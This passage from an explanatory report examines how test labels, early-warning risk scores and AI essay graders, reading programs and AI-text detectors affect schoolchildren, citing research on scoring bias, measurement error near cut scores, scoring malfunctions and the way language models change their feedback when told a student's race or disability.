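Both studies concern teenagers and official tests, which families tend to take seriously. The level a classroom app gives one essay probably matters less, but a child might get dozens of these levels in a year.

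### What the child concludes about herself

A label could affect a child by changing her view of her own ability. Papay and colleagues looked for signs of this in pupils' earlier results. They assumed that a label changes this view only if it differs from the pupil's last one. Near the bottom of the eighth-grade scale, the label mattered for pupils who had previously done better than "Warning", but not for those who had got "Warning" before. This suggests that an unexpected "Warning" discouraged pupils. Higher up the scale the pattern reversed, as if an unexpectedly good label had encouraged pupils.

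They also argue that pupils' reactions must be part of the explanation, because the effect depended on pupils' plans and teachers were unlikely to know them. This is plausible but not certain, since a school counsellor often knows which pupils are undecided about college and could use an "Advanced" label to urge them to go.

Learning how well they are doing can help pupils even when the news is bad. Brownstein describes an experiment in Mexico City by Matteo Bobba and Veronica Frisancho (2019), in which pupils from poor neighbourhoods took a mock entrance exam for secondary school. Some were told their scores, but they were not given labels. High scorers then became more likely to go to academic schools, and low scorers to vocational or technical ones. On-time graduation was 8 percentage points higher in the group that learned its scores than in schools that had no mock exam.

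### What the teacher expects

A label may also change how a teacher treats a child. In the most famous experiment on this, *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson randomly chose about a fifth of the pupils at a Californian elementary school and told teachers that a test had shown these pupils were about to make unusual progress. Eight months later the chosen pupils had gained about 12 IQ points and their classmates about 8, with most of the difference in the first two grades.

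This experiment tested a false, flattering label. Critics objected that the IQ test was unsuitable for the youngest children, who accounted for most of the effect, and other researchers often failed to reproduce the effect. When Stephen Raudenbush (1984) pooled 18 such experiments, he found that false information had an effect mainly when teachers had known the pupils for two weeks or less. After that, teachers apparently trusted what they had seen. If so, a label from software should matter most at the start of the school year or when a child changes schools.

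Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) reviewed more than three decades of this research and concluded that teachers' expectations are sometimes self-fulfilling, but that the effects are typically small and don't build up much over time. They found that expectations predict results mostly because teachers are fairly good judges. Learning and the Brain's *The Pygmalion Effect* discusses these findings alongside a 2018 review by Wang and colleagues, who found that 40% of studies on expectations and attainment had not taken account of where pupils started. Those studies can't show whether a teacher held a child back or had noticed that the child was already behind.

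Later meta-analyses put the effect anywhere from small to moderate, according to Fundació Bofill, a Catalan education foundation. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) followed 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms. Children whose teachers expected more of them than their measured ability and motivation justified tended to finish the year ahead of similar classmates. The study accounted for where the children started, but teachers may still have seen promise that the tests missed. *The effects of teacher expectation interventions on teachers' expectations and student achievement* points out that most research on expectations is correlational, so most of it has the same weakness.

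A low label may harm a child if her teacher believes it. The risk is probably modest on average, and greater for a young child whose teacher has just met her.

### What help the label brings

A bad label can help a child if it prompts someone to teach her more. Brownstein describes a Danish study by Beuchert, Eriksen and Krægpøth (2020) of a third-grade maths test with labels from "considerably below average" to "considerably above average". Pupils who scored just below the cutoff between two categories did slightly better in sixth-grade maths than those who scored just above it, by 0.06 standard deviations. The effect was largest at the boundary of the lowest category. The obvious explanation is that parents or teachers gave the lower-labelled pupils extra help.

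Labels can also draw help away from other children. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American schools faced penalties if too few pupils reached "Proficient", so teachers had a reason to concentrate on "bubble kids", those close to the cut score. The "Proficient" label made no difference in Massachusetts, and Papay and colleagues suggest one reason is that pupils on both sides of the line may have had the same extra attention. In Chicago, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) found that the law raised scores in the middle of the range but not among the weakest pupils, who had little chance of reaching the standard soon.

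### Wisconsin's early warnings

The best argument for labelling children is that it can bring help before a problem becomes hard to fix. About 6,000 pupils a year were dropping out of Wisconsin's public schools, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. Most left in the last two years of high school, but many had shown signs of trouble in middle school. In 2012 the department therefore launched a program to predict whether each middle school pupil in the state would graduate on time.

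The program learned from the records of earlier pupils whose outcomes the state already knew. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including attendance, suspensions, test scores, changes of school, family income and race, to give each child a score from 0 to 100. According to the department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the program then added and subtracted a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to get a range. It labelled the child "high risk" if the whole range fell below 78.5, "low risk" if it all lay above, and "moderate risk" otherwise. With a 3-point margin, a child with a score of 75 would be "high risk", one with 77 "moderate risk" and one with 82 "low risk".

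*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these predictions with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the "low risk" pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the "moderate risk" group and just under 70% of the "high risk" group. The labels therefore sorted pupils well, but a teacher who read "high risk" as "will drop out" would usually have been wrong.

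The ranking was less fair than it appears from these totals. Among pupils with a real 80% chance of graduating, White pupils had scores of around 35 and non-White pupils around 60. A school that worked up from the lowest score would have reached the White pupils first, though both groups needed help equally.

#### Did the label help?

Perdomo and colleagues used the regression-discontinuity design again, comparing pupils on either side of the line between "moderate" and "high" risk. If the warnings worked as intended, pupils who just qualified as "high risk" should have got more help and graduated more often. Their graduation rate was about 5 percentage points higher. A true gain of that size would be impressive, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the data can't rule out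 that the label had no effect.

The Wisconsin results make serious harm unlikely, at least for pupils near the cutoff between the two labels. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that "at-risk" labels become self-fulfilling, particularly once educators start to see pupils that way. If this had happened on a large scale in Wisconsin, "high risk" pupils should have graduated less often than near-identical pupils with the milder label. But the comparison can't show whether both labels did some harm, and graduation is not the only outcome that matters to a child.

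Many pupils may not have known about their label. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students wrote that they were shocked to learn about the system in eleventh grade, and they objected to its use of race. Others told The Markup that they found the labels stigmatising (García Mathewson, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, 2023).

The department recommended that schools start with "high risk" pupils, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it set no firm rules for how to help them and kept no systematic record of the help they got. Nobody can therefore tell whether pupils got good help that didn't work or never got it. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) makes the general point that predicting a pupil's results does not improve them unless someone acts, for example by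 arranging tutoring.

Randomised trials of similar systems were also disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues report that in one trial, with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, early warnings slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but did not reduce suspensions or the share of pupils with low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial ran long enough to show whether more pupils graduated.

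#### Help without individual labels

Perdomo and colleagues concluded that Wisconsin could have directed help just as well without scoring individual children. Pupils' chances depended so heavily on their school and district that adding personal details improved the predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Extra money or staff for such schools would reach many of the same children without anyone calling them "high risk". The researchers warn that this finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin is and may not hold in a place like New York City.

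In October 2023, after months of criticism, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores and told districts it was pausing the system, along with a similar one for college readiness, while it explored better tools. It asked schools to use local data in the meantime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, written almost two years later, lists the system as running from 2012 to 2023.

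### Rating a talk, a painting and a child

Newer software may label qualities that schools have rarely tried to measure. In July 2026, ETS (2026), the American testing organisation, announced that the AI company Legend.org had bought the Mastery Transcript Consortium, a group of schools that replace A–F grades with a record of skills such as communication and collaboration. The combined company now operates as Mastery.org. The 74's *The schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) reports that the consortium has 400 schools and describes a plan for AI to make a first assessment of pupils' essays, exams, presentations and art, and for the teacher to choose the final grade.

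Matt Sornson, a co-founder of Legend.org, told The 74 that the tools could assess communication from a recorded talk, using tone of voice, posture and eye contact. For art, he said, the AI would judge technical aspects and not whether a piece was good. He counted originality as a technical aspect, though many art teachers would call it a large part of what makes a piece good.

Some of these ratings describe the work and others describe the child.

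| Proposed rating | What the software would examine | What the rating describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm and pitch | The notes in a recording | The performance |
| Composition and use of materials | The picture | The work |
| Originality | The picture, compared with other pictures | The work, but the answer depends on the comparison |
| Tone of voice, posture and eye contact | The child's voice and body | Largely the child |
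| Communication skill | Ratings of several talks or pieces of writing | The child |

A useful check is whether the child could get a better rating by changing the work. She can move a figure in her painting or practise a difficult bar of music. She can also practise looking up from her notes during a talk, but eye contact is much harder for many autistic children, and some families teach children that it is rude to look an adult in the eye. A child can explain an idea clearly without eye contact. A teacher could find out whether her talk worked by asking the class what she had argued.

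Originality is also difficult to judge because it depends on what the child has already seen. A nine-year-old who works out for herself that distant trees should be smaller has done something original, even though many painters did it before her. Software can't determine from the finished picture alone what she had seen before she made it.

The same observation about a girl's talk can become a comment or a label. "You read the last two minutes from your notes" describes one talk, and she can act on it before the next. If her transcript says "Communication: developing", that describes her, and it goes to people who never heard the talk. Mastery.org's *Moving schools beyond grades* counts 1,017 colleges that accept the transcript.

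The company's founders, Sornson and Rasmussen, hope in *A New Chapter for Mastery.org* that students will be "seen in three dimensions" and not reduced to courses and grades. The transcript improves on a list of grades by including examples of the pupil's work, so an admissions officer can check a rating against them. But Scott Looney, who founded the consortium, told The 74 that AI could summarise those portfolios much faster than teachers or admissions staff can. An officer who reads only the summary is again relying on a label without checking it against the pupil's work.

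The teacher will also find it easier to exercise her final say over some ratings than others. She can look at a painting again in a minute and disagree with the software's assessment of its composition. To check a communication rating based on a year of recorded talks, she would have to watch them again or rely on her own memory of the child.

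## When the label is wrong

A mislabel is a label that does not match what the child can do or did. Some mislabels are chance errors, which come from the luck of one test on one day and matter most near a cut score. Others come from systematic error, which moves the scores of a whole group of children in the same direction. More testing reduces chance error but not systematic error. A malfunction is a technical fault that can give a good essay a score of zero, and it may stay hidden until somebody reads the work.

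### Just above the cut score

On any one test, a child may get a topic she likes, sleep badly or meet a strict marker. Her true score is the average she would get over many equivalent tests, and measurement error is the difference between that average and the score she got. The usual size of this difference is the standard error of measurement, for which OnlineStatBook's *Standard Error of Measurement* gives the formula:

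standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely all the children's scores are spread. Reliability is the correlation between children's scores on two equivalent versions of the test, and it runs from 0 to 1.

With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points. If a child's true score is 52 and the cut score is 50, she gets the lower label whenever measurement error lowers her score by more than 2 points, or half a standard error. If errors follow a bell curve, that happens about 31% of the time. Over five independent tests, her chance of getting the lower label at least once is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%.

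| True score | Chance of falling below 50 on one test | Chance of falling below 50 at least once in five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 97% |
| 52 | 31% | 84% |
| 54 | 16% | 58% |
| 58 | 2% | 11% |

A product that labels every piece of work will therefore call many competent children "below standard" at some point in the year. A teacher can avoid most of this by averaging the scores before comparing them with the cut. The average of five tests has a standard error of 4/√5, or about 1.8 points, which reduces the risk of a "below standard" label for the child with a true score of 52 from 31% to 13%.

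A child can also reach the standard by luck. A child with a true score of 48 has a 31% chance of doing so on any one test, and she may then miss help she needs.

In a real example from the Virginia Department of Education's *Standard Error of Measurement*, a pupil who answered 30 of 60 questions correctly on an eighth-grade science test scored 403, with a standard error of 15. The pass mark is 400, so if 403 were her true score she would fail about 42% of the time. About a third of scores fall more than one standard error from the true score, so the department understates the uncertainty when it describes the standard error as the distance to the highest or lowest score the pupil might have got. The error also varies with a pupil's level of achievement, as Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* explains, so a single figure for a whole test is a simplification.

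Since December 2025, Texas has rescored the long written answer on its STAAR reading test when a pupil's total is within one point of the next level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) reports that the process affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8 in Northside, a San Antonio district. Even a perfect second marker could remove only the first marker's error, not error caused by the topic or a bad night's sleep. Texas never lowers a score on review, so a child who landed just above the cutoff by luck keeps the better label.

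### When a whole group loses marks

Suppose a program takes two points off every essay by a child who speaks another language at home. If such a child has a true score of 52, her scores will average 50, and she will fall below the cut half of the time. Averaging five tests no longer protects her, because each score is missing the same two points.

High overall agreement with human markers doesn't rule this out. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, a 2026 paper, cites studies in which the best programs and human markers agreed on school essays at 0.75 to 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also cites evidence of bias by race, disability and income.

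#### Asian American pupils and the missing top marks

Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, using the same six-point guide as expert markers. They did not tell the model who wrote the essays. The Hechinger Report describes the 2024 results. The model gave an average score of 2.8, and the experts gave 3.7. For Asian American pupils, the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic pupils.

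The extra penalty may have more to do with strong writing than with race. The experts gave 732 sixes and GPT-4o gave three. Asian American pupils had the highest average from the experts, so they had the most to lose from a program that rarely gives top marks. If GPT-4o had reduced every score to 76% of the experts' score, Asian American pupils would have averaged about 3.25, very close to the 3.2 they received. Settling the matter would require comparing pupils whose essays the experts scored equally, but this calculation shows that a program can lower one group's scores more than others' even if it responds only to how well pupils write.

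Johnson and Zhang had not shown the model any marked essays. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each score and told it how common each score was. It still gave none of about 5,200 essays by middle and high school pupils a six. Only 0.61% of essays in this collection were sixes, but at that rate about 30 would be expected. The model also gave more threes and fours than human markers did, and fewer of every other score.

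Burleigh and colleagues found little demographic bias. The largest gap was between Black and Asian pupils, at 0.71 standard deviations, and the human markers' scores differed in the same direction. A gap like this doesn't establish whether the scoring was biased, because unequal schooling can produce real differences in how well children write, but the model and the human markers could also share a bias.

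Newer models still pull marks towards the middle, at least on university work. A project led by Deborah Talmi of Cambridge tested GPT-5.4 and recent Claude and Gemini models on 761 essays by British psychology students (24 Канал, *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*, in Ukrainian). The models typically gave a few points less to essays that lecturers had marked at 75, and a few points more to those marked at 50. A school that used such marks would under-rate its best writers and could overlook some of its weakest.

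#### Half-right answers

When AI marks short science answers, its errors are concentrated in answers of middling quality. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) used two questions that asked Israeli high school pupils why smoking or anaemia makes exercise harder. An expert had checked each answer for ten points that a full explanation should include. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 then did the same for 152 pupils, using ten sample answers for each point as a guide.

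The models agreed closely with the expert on answers that were completely right or wrong, but much less on those with roughly four to seven of the ten points. A second human expert was about equally accurate across the whole range, so the half-right answers were not impossible to mark. GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on 669 pupils' marked answers did better overall than any of the large ones. Teachers most need an accurate picture of the pupils who half understand a topic, and these pupils are often close to a cut score.

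#### English learners and dialect speakers

Grammar marks are a particular risk for children still learning English. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested several models that anyone can download on 6,482 essays by English learners. The best of them, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar about one point lower than human markers did on a five-point scale, and spelling and punctuation likewise. It scored cohesion, meaning how well the parts of the essay connect, only 0.1 points lower. The human markers may have made allowances for learners that the model, which had no information about the writers, did not.

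Five essays with human marks were enough to detect this bias for most combinations of model and skill, so a teacher could check a tool in an evening by marking a few essays herself before looking at its scores. The bias depends on the task. When Llama 3.1 70B used the full rubric to give a single overall score to essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, its average was only 0.05 below the human average.

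A model can sometimes work out a child's background from her writing. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could partly infer writers' first-language background from a collection of more than 25,000 essays. It made larger scoring errors for non-native writers when it correctly identified them as non-native.

Dialect seems to matter less in maths. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took 394 pupils' written explanations that contained features of African American English, such as "you is adding 200". They copied each explanation, changed one of these features to standard English, and had GPT-4o score both versions from 0 to 4. The average scores differed by only 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.09. But many of the copies still contained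 other dialect features, so the test could have missed a penalty for an answer written entirely in dialect.

When the researchers told GPT-4o not to penalise African American English, scores rose by 0.34 for the original answers and 0.26 for the altered ones. The second prompt also dropped the requirement that an answer needed a complete explanation to earn a 4. That easier standard could account for much of the rise, so the rise is not clear evidence of a hidden penalty.

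Essays are more exposed to this problem. Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier work in which human markers penalised African American grammar more heavily than bad writing, and GPT-4 was slightly less biased than they were. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 180 artificial answers with grammar errors, informal wording or non-native phrasing but unchanged content. These changes lowered essay scores even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore style, but mostly did not affect maths and programming scores. Whether a lower essay score is an error depends on the rubric. A child can fairly lose marks for grammar if the rubric includes it, but not under "use of evidence".

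### When the software mishears a child

Some reading programs listen to a child read aloud and mark the words she gets wrong. They depend on speech recognition, and most recognition systems were trained mainly on adult speech. Children have higher voices, their pronunciation is still developing, and beginning readers pause, repeat themselves and sound words out.

In *Kid-Whisper*, Ahmed Adel Attia and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition system on recordings of American pupils in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual science tutor. Whisper got about 13 to 14 words in every hundred wrong, depending on the version. Further training on children's speech reduced this to about 9.

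Judging reading is harder than transcribing speech because the program has to detect exactly where the child departed from the text. Speech recognition usually favours likely words, so if a child reads "the man rode his house", the program may write "horse" and miss her mistake. It may also mark a correctly read word as wrong because of her accent or a missing front tooth. *Automatic Assessment of Oral Reading Accuracy for Reading Diagnostics* (Bo Molenaar and colleagues, 2023) compared six systems on recordings of Dutch primary pupils. The best system scored 0.63 for agreement with human listeners on which words were read correctly, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

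A small error rate can produce many false corrections, because most children read most words correctly. Suppose a child reads 95 of 100 words correctly, and the program catches 70% of her mistakes but also marks 5% of her correct words as wrong. It will mark about eight words as wrong, nearly five of which she read correctly, and her accuracy will appear to be 92%. Many schools treat 95% as the level at which a child can read a book comfortably alone, so she may get an easier book than she needs.

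Accents and dialects probably make this worse for some groups. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that five commercial systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The speakers were adults, and the systems have improved since then, but the finding is a good reason to test a reading program on the children who will use it.

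### The essay that went from zero to six

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some of her pupils' scores on the state's MCAS tests did not match their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, rescored three of the essays. Two of the computer's scores were off by one or two points, but it had given the third essay zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

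The teacher had found a malfunction. The state's testing contractor investigated, and the state said roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays were scored wrongly, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue and said it was resolved in early August, before families would normally have seen the full reports.

Massachusetts had tested its scoring engine on close to 400,000 answers, and the engine met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures, according to the state education department's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (DESE, 2019). But a trial like that shows only how the engine scores when it is working properly.

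The state also routinely checks the computer's scores. People re-mark 10% of the essays it scores in grades 3 to 8 and score every grade 10 essay, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. If the faulty essays had the same 10% chance of a second reading as the rest, about 140 of them would have been among the roughly 75,000 that people re-marked. That is too few to change the average agreement between people and the computer. A search for very large disagreements, such as a zero against a six, would have been more likely to find them.

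The fault affected fewer than one essay in 500, so it barely changed the state's overall results. But it gave the child in Lowell a zero for a nearly perfect essay. Her teacher could spot the mistake because she knew how the child wrote.

### Third grade in Dallas

The Dallas school district sent about 450 third-grade reading tests back to the state for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

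The district chose which tests to send for review and had a strong incentive to pick those with scores that looked too low, so these figures do not mean that 85% of Dallas third-graders had the wrong score. If 9,000 third-graders had taken the test, for instance, about 380 raised scores would show that at least 4% were too low, but not whether the rest were correct. Texas does not lower scores on review, so the exercise could not reveal any that were too high.

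When a Texas appeals court ruled against districts that had sued over the tests, Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a computer and a person agree, but not necessarily which is right. His objection is reasonable when they differ by a point, but less convincing when they differ by four points out of ten, since trained markers using the same guide should rarely be that far apart.

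Third grade also stands out, and selection doesn't easily explain why. Dallas picked tests from other grades too, yet only 35% of all the tests it sent in came back with higher scores. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent in, compared with 28% for all grades. Something probably went wrong in scoring eight- and nine-year-olds' essays, though the published figures can't show whether the cause was a malfunction, a poorly trained engine or a guide that markers found hard to apply.

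The guide or the question may be part of the problem. In 2026, about half of Texas third-graders got zero on the long written answer and none got nine or ten out of ten, according to *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* by ATPE, a Texas teachers' association. When half the children get zero, their teachers learn very little from the scores about what those children can do.

People gave many of the disputed scores. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that Texas raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026 after 64,489 rescoring requests. Computers had given 58% of those scores. People had given the other 42%, although they mark only about a quarter of the answers. Human markers may get the harder answers, so the comparison is not quite fair to them, but it shows that replacing the computer with people would not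 end the errors.

An even larger correction that year involved short typed answers, not the essay-scoring engine. The Texas Tribune's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 Texas pupils gained credit after experts reviewed these answers. As an example of an answer experts might credit, the state gave "ferst" where the scoring rules required "first". A rule that rejects misspellings wrongly denies credit to every child who understood the passage but can't spell the word.

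### "AI-written"

More than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used AI detectors in the 2024–25 school year, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. A detector looks for patterns more common in text from language models than in text from people. Many early detectors relied heavily on how predictable each word was, so they were more likely to mislabel the work of children who wrote in plain, common words, as language learners often do.

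Even when a detector is accurate, a large share of the essays it flags can be the work of honest pupils. Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written, and its detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 80 AI-written essays and 18 honest ones, so about 18% of the flagged essays would be honest work.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
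| AI-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written by the pupil | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 flags, 18 (about 18%) are wrong. A flagged pupil is therefore 82% likely to have cheated, not 98% as a teacher who hears "2% false positives" may assume. That likelihood depends on how many pupils cheat. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 16 of them and about 20 essays that pupils wrote themselves, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

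The risk to one child also grows with each essay. If errors were independent, an honest pupil who handed in 20 essays would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag. But errors probably depend on how a child writes, so fewer pupils would get a false flag but some would get several. A teacher might easily mistake repeated flags for proof.

Error rates differ widely between detectors and between groups of writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 practice essays for the TOEFL exam by Chinese writers. The detectors classified nearly all of the eighth-graders' essays correctly but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the figure fell to about 12%.

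The best detectors have since improved a lot. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts such as news articles, reviews and résumés. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors on longer passages, while the open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. The tests did not include school essays, so they don't show how accurate any of these detectors would be on a twelve-year-old's homework. Turnitin, whose detector many schools use, reports a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which it finds more than 20% AI writing.

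Teachers can also misread the number a detector returns. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* explains that GPTZero's figure is an estimated probability that a person wrote the whole document, not the share of the text that a person wrote. Figures from different products are not interchangeable either. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* reports that three detectors gave average scores of 21%, 38% and 52% to the same abstracts, which were written by researchers and improved with help from AI.

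In December 2025, NPR reported that a teacher in Maryland had lowered a 17-year-old student's grade on an assignment about the music she listened to, because a detector showed a 31% probability that she had used AI. Even if that figure was accurate, the student had more likely written it herself. After meeting the student's mother, the teacher accepted that the work was the student's own. The student began running her homework through several detectors before handing it in, which added about half an hour to each assignment.

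In a case in Hingham, Massachusetts, a teacher had better evidence than a detector's flag alone. After the detector flagged a high school student's history project, the teacher also checked the document's revision history, which showed that he had spent far less time on it than his classmates had spent on theirs. The project also cited books that did not exist. In November 2024 a federal judge declined to order the school to change his grade.

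### How often people mislabel children

Software has to be compared with the people who would otherwise do the marking, and their record is poor. Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott (1912) sent the same two English papers to about 140 American high schools. On a 100-point scale, one paper got marks from 64 to 98 and the other from 50 to 98. Hunter Brimi (2011) ran a similar study with 73 teachers trained in a common method for assessing writing, and their marks for a single essay ranged from 50 to 96.

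Trained examiners are more consistent, but many grades still depend on who marks the work. In 2018, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, estimated how often a candidate gets the grade that a senior examiner's marks would have produced. The estimate was 96% for a maths qualification and 52% for one in English language and literature.

When Texas ran its 2023 answers through its scoring engine, the engine and a human marker gave the same score at least as often as two human markers did, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*. But an engine that learns from human scores can also learn the markers' prejudices, and good agreement with the markers won't reveal those prejudices.

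Irrelevant information about a student can bias the marks they get. John Malouff and Einar Thorsteinsson (2016) pooled 20 experiments in which markers knew something of this kind, such as the student's race or past performance, and found that it shifted marks by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. David Quinn (2020) showed 1,549 teachers a second-grader's story about a brother, named Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other. Teachers were about five percentage points less likely to say the writing was at grade level when the brother was named Dashawn. The difference disappeared when they scored the story using a rubric with specific criteria.

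Quinn's result supports part of the argument that automated scoring can be fairer. A fixed guide helped, but teachers applied it, so a school can get that benefit without software. A biased engine can also affect every child in a state, whereas a prejudiced teacher affects only her own classes. However, a researcher can run thousands of essays through an engine to find its bias, which nobody can do with a teacher.

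The best evidence that a uniform procedure can be fairer than adults' judgement comes from a study of which children get noticed for gifted classes. In *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students in gifted education*, David Card and Laura Giuliano (2016) studied a large Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to suggest children for these classes. In 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a short reasoning test. Children who did well then took a full IQ test with a psychologist, and the standard for entry stayed the same.

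The share of children placed in gifted classes rose by 180% among disadvantaged children, 130% among Hispanic children and 80% among Black children. Many of these children had already been able enough, but no adult had put them forward. The screening test, which did not use AI, only determined which children a psychologist would look at more closely. The district later suspended the program to save money, and the old gaps returned.

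## When the software is told who the child is

The software produced the labels described so far, but it can also be given labels in the learner description, and these can change the feedback a child reads about her work. Many school platforms already hold records of attainment, language status and disability. As The Hechinger Report points out, an AI tool built into such a platform may have access to far more of this information than a teacher would choose to share.

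### One essay, thirteen prompts

Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University measured the effect of these descriptions in *Marked Pedagogies*. They used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. They gave each essay to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and told each model to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on specific passages to help the student revise.

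They then repeated the request twelve times, each time adding one sentence about the writer, such as "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." Counting the plain request, this produced 13 sets of comments per essay from each model, or 31,200 in all. Every essay got every description, regardless of who wrote it, so any consistent difference in the comments came from the added sentence.

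To find the differences, the researchers pooled the comments written under one description and compared them with another pool. They compared "Black" with "White" and "unmotivated" with "motivated", for example, but compared "English language learner" and "learning disability" with the plain request. For each word they calculated a log-odds ratio:

log-odds ratio = ln(odds of the word in pool A ÷ odds of the word in pool B)

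A word's odds are the number of times it appears divided by the number of other words in the pool. In an invented example, "spelling" appears 300 times in 100,000 words of comments for English learners and 100 times in 100,000 words of ordinary comments. Its odds are about three times as high in the comments for English learners, and the natural log of that ratio is about 1.1. A word that appears three times in the first pool and once in the second has about the same ratio, but that could easily be luck. Dividing the log of each ratio by its standard error gives about 9.5 for "spelling" and 0.95 for the rare word. The researchers kept words that scored above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and appeared at least 30 times. They also adjusted the ratios to make those of rare words more stable.

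The researchers removed words tied to the essay topics, then listed the 20 most distinctive words for each description, using only words that stood out in more than one model. They then measured the share of words in the comments that came from each list, leaving out topic words and very common words such as "the".

| Description added | Some words on its list | Share with plain request | Share with description | Relative rise |
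|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | spelling, verb, mistake | 4.9% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Learning disability | try, let's, simpler | 3.3% | 6.6% | 102% |
| Low achievement | unclear, error, proofread | 10.6% | 13.0% | 22% |
| Unmotivated | let's, love, interesting | 5.8% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% | 180% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.7% | 3.7% | 118% |
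| Asian | respect, academic, culture | 2.4% | 3.9% | 59% |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful | 6.1% | 6.7% | 9% |

The 180% rise for "Black" is the most striking figure, but it starts from a low base and amounts to about two extra words per hundred. The label "English language learner" added nearly four. Describing the writer as White also raised the share of words from the "Black" list, by 34%, so any mention of race brought in some of this language. The label "female" had little effect, although comments to girls were among the most widely quoted results.

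When the request didn't describe the student, the comments were more like those for a weak pupil than those for a strong one. Words from the low-achievement list made up 10.6% of these comments, compared with about 6.4% when the request said that the student exceeded standards.

### What the comments said

When the software was told that the student was an English learner, one of its comments read, "The correct spelling is 'technology'." When it was given no description of the student, one read, "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." The spelling correction gives the writer less to think about than the suggestion to add evidence.

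A comment for a girl began "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" A comment for a boy read "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." GPT-3.5 also suggested that a girl explain how community service could benefit "girls like us". For a pupil described as Black, GPT-4o wrote "Your personal story is powerful!" and suggested connecting it with other people's experiences.

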